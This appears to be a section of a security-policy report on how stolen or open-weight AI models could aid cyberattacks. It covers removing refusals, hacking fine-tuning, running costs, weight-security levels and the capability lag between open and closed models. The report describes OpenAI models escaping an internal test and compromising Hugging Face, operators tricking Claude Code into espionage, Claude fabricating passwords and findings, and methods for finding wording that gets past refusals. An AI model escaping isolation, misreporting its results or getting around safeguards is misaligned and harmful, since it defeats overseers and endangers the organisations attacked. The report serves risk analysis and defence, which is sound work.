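A closed model's users send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can record or block them, or close the account. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machines instead. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists protections that then stop working, including limits on the number of requests, access controls, watermarks and monitoring. Investigators would also find it hard to trace an attack to the model.

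The filters around a model don't come with its weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary of the company's document. Fable 5 has broader filters and is generally available, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

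The copy is also permanent, although the thief is stuck with the version they took while the developer's customers move on to better ones.

An attacker can also use a private copy to attack the developer's product. They can search the copy for wording that gets past the model's refusals, with no risk to an account, and then try that wording on the public service, though the service's filters may still block it. The attacker would also see the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic shows its customers only in summary, partly so that rivals can't train their own models on it.

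### Removing refusals and adding ability

An attacker can remove a model's refusals to get access to abilities it already has, or fine-tune it on attacks, which is supposed to give it abilities it lacks. People often conflate these two gains, although they can differ greatly in size.

Suppose a model could build 20 exploits out of 100 but refuses 15 of those 20 requests, so its user gets 5. Removing the refusals would give the user 20, and fine-tuning that made the model a tenth better would raise that to 22. Removing refusals would then account for 15 of the 17 extra exploits. An attacker who could already talk the model out of refusing would gain only the other 2.

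Someone with a model's weights can often easily reverse the refusals its developer trained into it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI was about to release. The altered model almost never refused unsafe requests and was about as capable as before.

How much the training helped depended on the subject. The original model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, and the trained version beat the human experts. The original never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results there.

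*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on 40 hacking exercises, and it solved 11. On several others, the model offered general advice instead of attempting the exercise. The report describes these responses as possible "soft refusals" that may partly explain why the model solved none of the hardest exercises.

### OpenAI's worst-case experiment

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss as good at hacking as they could. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

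They trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, some at high school or university level and others with no set level. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model had a command line with security tools and a web browser that blocked pages containing the solutions.

The researchers kept a set of professional-level exercises and five cyber ranges for the final test. They compared the model only with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. Some of the scores below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

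| Test | Effect of the training | Trained model compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional exercises, 12 attempts each | Slight gain, within the margin of error | 3 percentage points lower |
| Five cyber ranges, no hints | None (0% before and after) | No difference (0% for both) |

Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded on the ranges when given hints, but the model card says that none did.

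The researchers also tried training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. They then estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again, using a version of the formula for repeated attempts:

*Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for a model repeating its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, so a model with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed 65% of the time instead of almost always. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software,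 but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

The training added so little because gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and a few hundred hacking exercises didn't fix these problems. The web browser hardly helped either, since the model didn't try to use it in 74% of its attempts.

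OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, so it had a reason to prefer a reassuring result. But it used its best training methods, which few attackers could match. The training data is a bigger problem. Wallace and colleagues admit that it was small and contained no real zero-days, and a state's hacking agency would presumably have years of its own exploits to train on.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the trained model was better at hacking than other open-weight models. The researchers compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 on biology, but on hacking they compared it only with o3.

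### Larger gains from more training data

Other researchers have trained open-weight models on far more hacking data, with better results. The data is mostly command-by-command records of an agent working through an exercise. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (August 2025) used only 486 records of successful attempts by two larger open-weight models to train three smaller ones.

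Such records are scarce, so some researchers have begun to produce artificial ones, according to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026). *Cyber-Zero* (2025) turned people's written solutions into simulated attempts without running the exercises. It reports that models trained this way caught up with closed models on several sets of exercises.

By September 2026, an independent team of seven people had collected 164,269 records, keeping only those they had verified by running them (Li, W and colleagues, 2026, *Feyospace-v1*). The tasks included capture-the-flag exercises, building complete exploits and attacking device software. The team's three models improved on the untouched versions by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag exercises.

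The abstract doesn't specify whether those gains are in percentage points or relative. The best of the three models scored 63.24% on CyberGym, placing tenth on the public leaderboard. Assuming it improved by the average amount, its starting score was about 39% if the gains are in percentage points and 51% if they are relative.

Either way, this gain is much larger than OpenAI's. More data and more varied tasks probably explain part of the difference. The starting models may also have had more room to improve, since Li and colleagues say that a lack of good teachers and realistic practice environments limits open-weight models more directly than size does.

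A stolen frontier model would probably respond to fine-tuning more like gpt-oss. OpenAI already trains some of its models to find vulnerabilities, so a thief who trained one on a few hundred more exercises would be repeating that work. This is conjecture, because outsiders don't have the weights to test it. If it's right, fine-tuning helps people who start from free models more than it helps thieves.

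### How well exercises predict real attacks

OpenAI's experiment shows that exercise scores can poorly predict how well a model performs in longer attacks. The trained gpt-oss came within three points of o3 on professional exercises, yet neither model could complete even an easy cyber range without hints. Wallace and colleagues say the ranges are simpler than a real company's network.

Small differences in scores may also mean very little. *Cyber-Zero* found and repaired faults in 6% of the tasks in existing capture-the-flag benchmarks, twice the gap between the scores of gpt-oss and o3. The usual difficulty ratings are based on how quickly people solve each exercise, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that these ratings don't always match how difficult the exercises are for models.

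Exercises can also make models look weaker than they are. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of six models on 240 exercises, counts an attempt as a failure once it has cost $3. That limit is sensible for a research budget, but an attacker who expects to make $100,000 from an exploit wouldn't stop at $3. OpenAI warns in its model card that its scores are probably lower bounds, because a better harness could raise them substantially.

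### What it costs to run a stolen model

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The sizes of the leading closed models are secret, so this estimate uses Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, as a substitute. At one byte per weight, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips. The model also needs working memory, so a reasonable minimum is 16 chips, or two ordinary eight-chip servers.

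Chip prices vary a lot, so the table uses two hourly rates, the $2 assumed earlier for training and the $4.50 implied by Wei and colleagues' budget of $36 for eight hours on one H100. The purchase price assumes $30,000 per chip and excludes other equipment. The figures in the second column are a guess for a much larger closed model.

| | 1 trillion weights (Kimi K2) | 5 trillion weights (hypothetical) |
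|---|---|---|
| H100 chips needed | 16 | 80 |
| Rent per month at $2 per chip-hour | $23,000 | $115,000 |
| Rent per month at $4.50 per chip-hour | $52,000 | $259,000 |
| Purchase price of the chips | $480,000 | $2.4 million |

Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, would roughly halve these costs but could make the model somewhat worse. The same servers can handle many requests at once, so a group running dozens of agents wouldn't need to pay for separate servers for each one.

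Even an individual could run such a model briefly, since $10,000 would rent the 16 chips for 6 to 13 days. That might be long enough to build a few exploits, but the person would first have to obtain the weights.

Running the model also takes skill. Free software can run well-known open-weight models, but it wouldn't support a secret architecture. The thief would have to steal the developer's code for running the model, or work out the design from the weight files and write new code. This is the only situation in which a leaked architecture would really help an attacker. A novice couldn't do this work, but an engineer with experience of running large models probably could, and a state or a well-funded criminal group could hire one.

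Stealing weights is a poor way to save money. GPT-6 Sol found crashes in Windows components for about $37 each in model fees, so $23,000 would pay for more than 600 at that rate. Stealing a model makes sense only for an attacker who wants an ability the developer doesn't sell, or who can't risk the developer seeing what they do.

### Known leaks and break-ins

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who had permission to use them, not from break-ins. In early 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. In early 2024, an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

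Outsiders have broken into frontier developers without any reported theft of weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 did not reach its weights.

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Getting into a company's systems is only a first step towards reaching its weights, but it is worrying that so small a team managed it with a rival's commercial model.

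The intruder may also be one of the developer's own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal security tests in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a developer might not notice one or might not disclose it. Developers take the possibility seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that they have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies because foreign spies are targeting them.

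### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, provides the usual framework for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a flaw or using a stolen password. Others involve bribing or threatening employees, tampering with equipment before delivery, or physically entering a data centre.

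RAND then defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals and small groups looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

A developer has to defend against every likely route to the weights, because a thief needs only one. For example, perfect encryption doesn't help much if one engineer acting alone can copy the weights.

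On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two people familiar with the matter and which Reuters couldn't verify. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair complaint about the exact rating.

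But Anthropic's own account is similar. In its August risk report, Anthropic says its security measures are designed to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using new zero-days. It adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard needed to stop those attackers.

The practitioner's summary lists ten of Anthropic's controls. For example, two people have to approve access to the weights, and staff with special cloud privileges have to log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems. This works well for weights because they are so large that copying them slowly gives the company time to notice. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying a trillion-weight model would take almost 12 days, and copying one five times as large would take about 58. Anthropic has withheld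 caveats about six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

Level 5 may be beyond any company acting alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites RAND's view that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry reach level 4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Regulators have asked for less; De Gregorio notes that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers referred to level 3.

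### Are weights worth extreme protection?

The argument for extreme protection is that whoever steals the weights gets what the developer paid for in training, and the theft can't be undone. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that level 3 is "well below what you need" against a state like China. Former deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger thinks the developers could do much more and should be legally required to.

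The opposing view is that free models improve so quickly that most criminals have no reason to steal one. A rough formula helps show when that is true:

*Value of a theft = (monthly gain over the best free model − monthly running cost) × months until free models catch up − cost of the theft*

Suppose a stolen model would earn a criminal group $300,000 a month more than the best free one and cost $115,000 a month to run. If free models catch up in six months, the theft is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1.11 million, including the risk of prison. If they catch up in three months, the limit is $555,000. Breaking into a company with security designed to keep criminals out would probably cost more than that, although bribing an employee might not. This calculation leaves out exploits built during those months, which keep working until somebody patches the flaws.

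Criminals seem to be managing without stolen weights. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and in all of them the attackers used the company's ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But it can only see what happens on its own service, so somebody running a stolen copy wouldn't appear in the report.

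The argument is much weaker for states. A state may value a single exploit against a rival government more than a criminal group values a year's income, and it may not be able to wait six months. It could also steal a model that the developer hasn't released, which would give it a longer lead over free models. According to the practitioner's summary, Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it closes the easier routes to its models, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly.

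Criminals who would never try to steal a model's weights could still benefit if someone else did. The group behind WannaCry, for instance, got the EternalBlue exploit from a leak. If a state stole a frontier model and then lost control of its copy, or a hacktivist posted the weights online, criminals would only have to pay for the hardware to run it.

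## How much do freely downloadable models already give attackers?

Freely downloadable models can already do roughly what the best closed models could do four to seven months earlier. Since November 2026, they have been able to take over a small simulated company network without human help, for about $42 in model fees per successful attack. Leaked or stolen internals help attackers only to the extent that they add to what these models already provide.

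The lag also limits how long a stolen model stays valuable. Several groups measured the lag for hacking in 2026 and got fairly similar estimates, although it seems longer for building exploits than for moving through a weakly defended network.

### The UK's test of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. AISI measured each open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases.

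The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does from its binary. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 need a specialist with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

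The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

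AISI concluded that the lag was 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. V4-Pro's lag on the range was evidently longer than 7 months, so the estimate describes the best open-weight model. That estimate is the right one to use here because an attacker can download whichever model is best.

AISI puts less weight on the range result than on the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges. A stall is also hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may just be bad at sustaining a long task, which a better harness could fix.

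The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in its own tests. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the best closed models were far ahead by then. On ExploitBench, the test built on 41 patched Chrome flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in a separate test, but never refused to develop an exploit when the request came as an ordinary agent task.

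### Cheaper attempts and better elicitation

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. The table gives AISI's estimates, based on the developers' advertised prices.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
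| One task that both models always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

One range run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 with V4-Pro. The extra runs wouldn't help an attacker if V4-Pro got stuck at the same step every time. But for a task it can already do, V4-Pro costs about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5, which matters to a criminal group with thousands of possible victims.

The tests probably understate what the open-weight models can do. AISI made no special effort to elicit their full ability and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The token limits may have caused a larger underestimate. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours.

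GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, so this doesn't show that open-weight models would gain more from a larger budget. But an attacker can afford many more tokens from a cheap model than from an expensive one. If AISI had given every model the same amount of money instead of the same number of tokens, it would probably have found a shorter lag.

### Kimi K3's missing exploits

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it jointly between those dates. Their preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading closed models.

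The gap was widest on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 achieved full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20. Mythos Preview had already achieved it on 21 in the spring.

Overall scores make the gap look smaller. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. ExploitBench gives partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits, even though an attacker who gets only that far hasn't broken in.

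On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models in earlier tests had finished it in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody gave it a way in.

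Kimi K3 could sometimes get through an entire simulated network, but it couldn't finish a single browser exploit. The Decoder suggests a plausible but unproven explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs (distillation), Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced attacks out of those outputs.

The testers turned off the closed models' external safeguards, such as filters, to see their full abilities. The result is therefore a good guide to what a thief would gain from stealing the weights, since the safeguards run separately on the developer's servers. But it exaggerates the gap for an attacker with an ordinary paid account, who would have to get past the safeguards.

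### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox exploits

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It could build complete exploits, an ability Anthropic's researchers compared to that of Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from making the release of GLM-5.3 look reckless.

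But researchers at Epoch AI, an independent group that studies AI progress, showed that GLM-5.3 can break into software that millions of people use. They studied the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla publishes Firefox's code, so anyone can see a fix as soon as Mozilla adds it and try to work out the flaw it corrects.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit was a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each cost about $1,000 in computing. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A 2017 estimate put the time needed to turn a vulnerability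 into an exploit at about three weeks.

The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, much of it on building a realistic test environment and on early experiments. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, none of which worked. The exploits for the most recent Firefox versions relied on another flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla has since fixed it, so repeating the attack should now be harder.

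Still, this is better evidence about real attackers than any benchmark score. GLM-5.3 needed no leaked code because the fixes were public, and the researchers got no refusals from any company hosting the model. With stolen frontier weights, the same attacker might also have succeeded against Chrome, but would have gained little against Firefox.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to invited organisations in June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones.

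Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi and Mythos 5 ran in the same harness with the same hacking tools. Both could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt on at least the first two ranges. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, while Kimi ran as Moonshot offers it and refused nothing.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
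| Doing Life: 23 steps, starting inside the network | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, reaching step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10, reaching step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: starting outside, with patched machines | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy: no planted way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so Mythos 5 could be noticeably better or worse. AISI also didn't test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

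Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42, and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. The $42 seems to cover only the attempts that worked. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 to break into a network like Doing Life and $420 to break into one like the advanced version. Failed attempts may cost more, since a stuck model can use up its whole token budget. These sums are still small compared with what a break-in can earn.

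The newest closed models have gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the hardest network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models also found routes that AISI hadn't planted. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, though a setup error had given it a head start.

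AISI tested both models with their hacking safeguards off, so OpenAI's customers don't get this ability, or at least not easily. Somebody who stole the weights would get it. Breaking into a better-secured network is therefore an example of what stolen weights could give attackers in December 2026 beyond what the best free model offers.

### Networks without defenders

None of these simulated networks had a security team to investigate alerts or reset stolen passwords, so a real company might stop an attack at step 5 that would have reached step 23 on the range. The Doing Life networks had antivirus software, which both models got around, but software that blocks known malware is a much weaker defence than people who respond to an intrusion.

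The lack of defenders probably distorts the models' measured abilities more than the lag between open and closed models, since both faced the same easy conditions. But if the best closed models were much better at avoiding detection, these ranges wouldn't show it, and stolen weights would be more useful to attackers than the comparison suggests.

### How long is the lag?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published its own estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which combined results from several hacking benchmarks into one index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

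Open-weight models seem to lag less in other subjects. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the average lag since January 2026 was four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different general index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
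| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months |

The hacking estimates agree surprisingly well, given that they use different models and tests. I trust a range of four to seven months more than any single figure in it. The December result also suggests that the lag stopped shrinking in the second half of 2026, since AISI says it has "broadly held".

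The lag measured on the day an open-weight model comes out grows each day until a better one is released. Raschka shows that Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. An attacker who needs a tool today faces this longer lag.

### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Few of the usual safeguards survive the release of a model's weights, but a developer can try to keep the model from learning to hack by removing hacking material from the training data. If the model never learned to hack, an attacker can't unlock the ability and would have to add it by fine-tuning, which takes data and skill.

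Moonshot says it removed hacking data before releasing Kimi. It reports that Kimi scored 81.0% on the company's own test, against a comparison score of 90.5%. Even if the removal explains the whole difference, Kimi still scored about nine tenths as high. The test is unpublished, so outsiders can't check what it measured or whether it included anything as difficult as a full browser exploit.

The later results don't suggest that removing the data did much to protect anyone. Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked simulated networks about as well as a closed model that Anthropic restricts because of its hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have done even better with the removed data, or the removal might have mainly affected exploit building, which AISI didn't test in December. But Ament and colleagues thought early benchmark results showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at exploit building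 too.

One reason to expect modest results from this method is that most of what a model needs to attack a network is ordinary technical knowledge, such as how operating systems work, how to write and debug programs, and how to run a long job without supervision. A developer can't remove that knowledge without ruining the model for its paying customers.

### How much of a head start does a thief get?

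If free models will match a closed model after a known lag, the value of stealing its weights falls with every month after release:

*Head start = lag − months between the model's release and the theft*

If freely downloadable models lag frontier models by six months, weights stolen on release day give the thief a head start of at most about six months. That shrinks to about three months if the theft happens three months after release, and to zero after six. A theft before release lengthens the head start by the time left until release.

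| When the thief takes the weights | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before release | 6 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| On release day | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months |
| 6 months after release | None | None | 1 month |

These are upper limits, because the thief also needs time to get the stolen model running. For the invented criminal group, which would clear $185,000 a month, a theft on release day would be worth at most $740,000 if freely downloadable models are four months behind, and at most about $1.3 million if they are seven months behind.

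The calculation holds only if future open-weight models catch up as quickly as past ones did, and they may not after a sudden jump by the closed models. In July, AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Adding that to a six-month lag gives about 13 months, so somebody who stole Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 might have expected to stay ahead of open-weight models until May 2027.

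Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out just under seven months after Mythos Preview, and the model matched Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, at attacking networks on the ranges. The thief's lead may have lasted longer for exploits, since Kimi K3 still couldn't finish any on ExploitBench more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A single estimate of the lag would hide this difference, and a thief who wants browser exploits should care only about the lag for browser exploits.

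The calculation would also fail if the few companies that publish near-frontier weights stopped doing so. A law might stop them, or they might want to charge for their best models. The lag would then grow by a month every month, and stolen weights would keep their value much longer. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre currently expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

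### Should developers publish the weights?

The case against publishing a model that is good at hacking is that its developer can't stop misuse or take the model back. If every developer kept such models closed, defenders would have more time to fix their software before criminals got the same tools. The organisations in Project Glasswing had used their early access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by the time Fasano and colleagues wrote about GLM-5.3.

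Open-weight models also help defenders, as both Anthropic and AISI acknowledge. A hospital or bank can adapt one to its own systems and run it on its own machines, without sending confidential data to an AI company. The developer can't change or withdraw that copy. Losing access is a practical concern, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found when a US export order cut it off from Mythos in June 2026.

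The strongest example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to use hosted AI models to investigate, but the models refused, so the staff used an open-weight one.

Refusals like these are hard to avoid, because an investigator has to study the same attack code a criminal would want help with. A developer could approve trusted investigators in advance and relax the filters for them. But a company that has just found an intruder can't wait days for approval, and many small organisations would never have applied. Closed models are also becoming stricter. Martin reports that Anthropic announced on 8 December that it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, presumably including some who do this work to protect their own systems.

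AI companies have also signed a letter against a ban on open-weight models. They have an obvious commercial interest, but a national ban has a serious practical problem because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the US had banned publishing weights, attackers could still have downloaded Moonshot's better model. A ban on using the Chinese models would mostly affect people who obey the law.

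A ban that every country followed would be different, and a simple formal model shows whom it would delay. Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights in month *R* but withholds them for *d* months. Somebody who could get the same ability by another route in month *A* is then delayed by:

*Delay = min(R + d, A) − min(R, A)*

where "min" means the earlier of the two dates. People who already have another route aren't delayed at all, and those who will never have one are delayed by the full *d* months. In this invented example, the developer withholds the weights from month 6 to month 12.

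| Who wants the ability | When they could get it another way | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| State with a strong model of its own | Month 3 | None |
| Criminal group that learns to get past a closed model's safeguards | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Novice attacker | Never | 6 months |
| Large company with early access to a closed model | Month 0 | None |
| Small company that waits for approval | Month 10 | 4 months |
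| Volunteer who maintains free software and never gets approval | Never | 6 months |

Withholding thus doesn't slow the most dangerous attackers, and it delays the weakest defenders as much as the weakest attackers. But the large company can use those six months to fix software that the small company and everyone else also use. How much withholding helps therefore depends on how quickly fixes reach users, and GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that users had not yet received.

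## How do attackers get help from AI without any internals?

Attackers mostly use the same commercial AI models as everyone else, through their own accounts or with access stolen from paying customers. Nobody has shown that any of the campaigns described below involved stolen weights or leaked source code. But most of the evidence comes from AI developers, who can only see what happens on their own services.

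### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on roughly 30 organisations, with a handful succeeding. The group used accounts on Anthropic's service, six months before the Claude Code leak.

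The group's own software mostly connected Claude to existing tools, such as free network scanners and password crackers. It split each attack into small jobs, handed them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. The operators misled Claude about what the work was for.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Humans picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from finding a flaw to exploiting it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. These figures may overstate Claude's contribution because they leave out the time spent building the software. Choosing a good target could also contribute as much as many hours of scanning.

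Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

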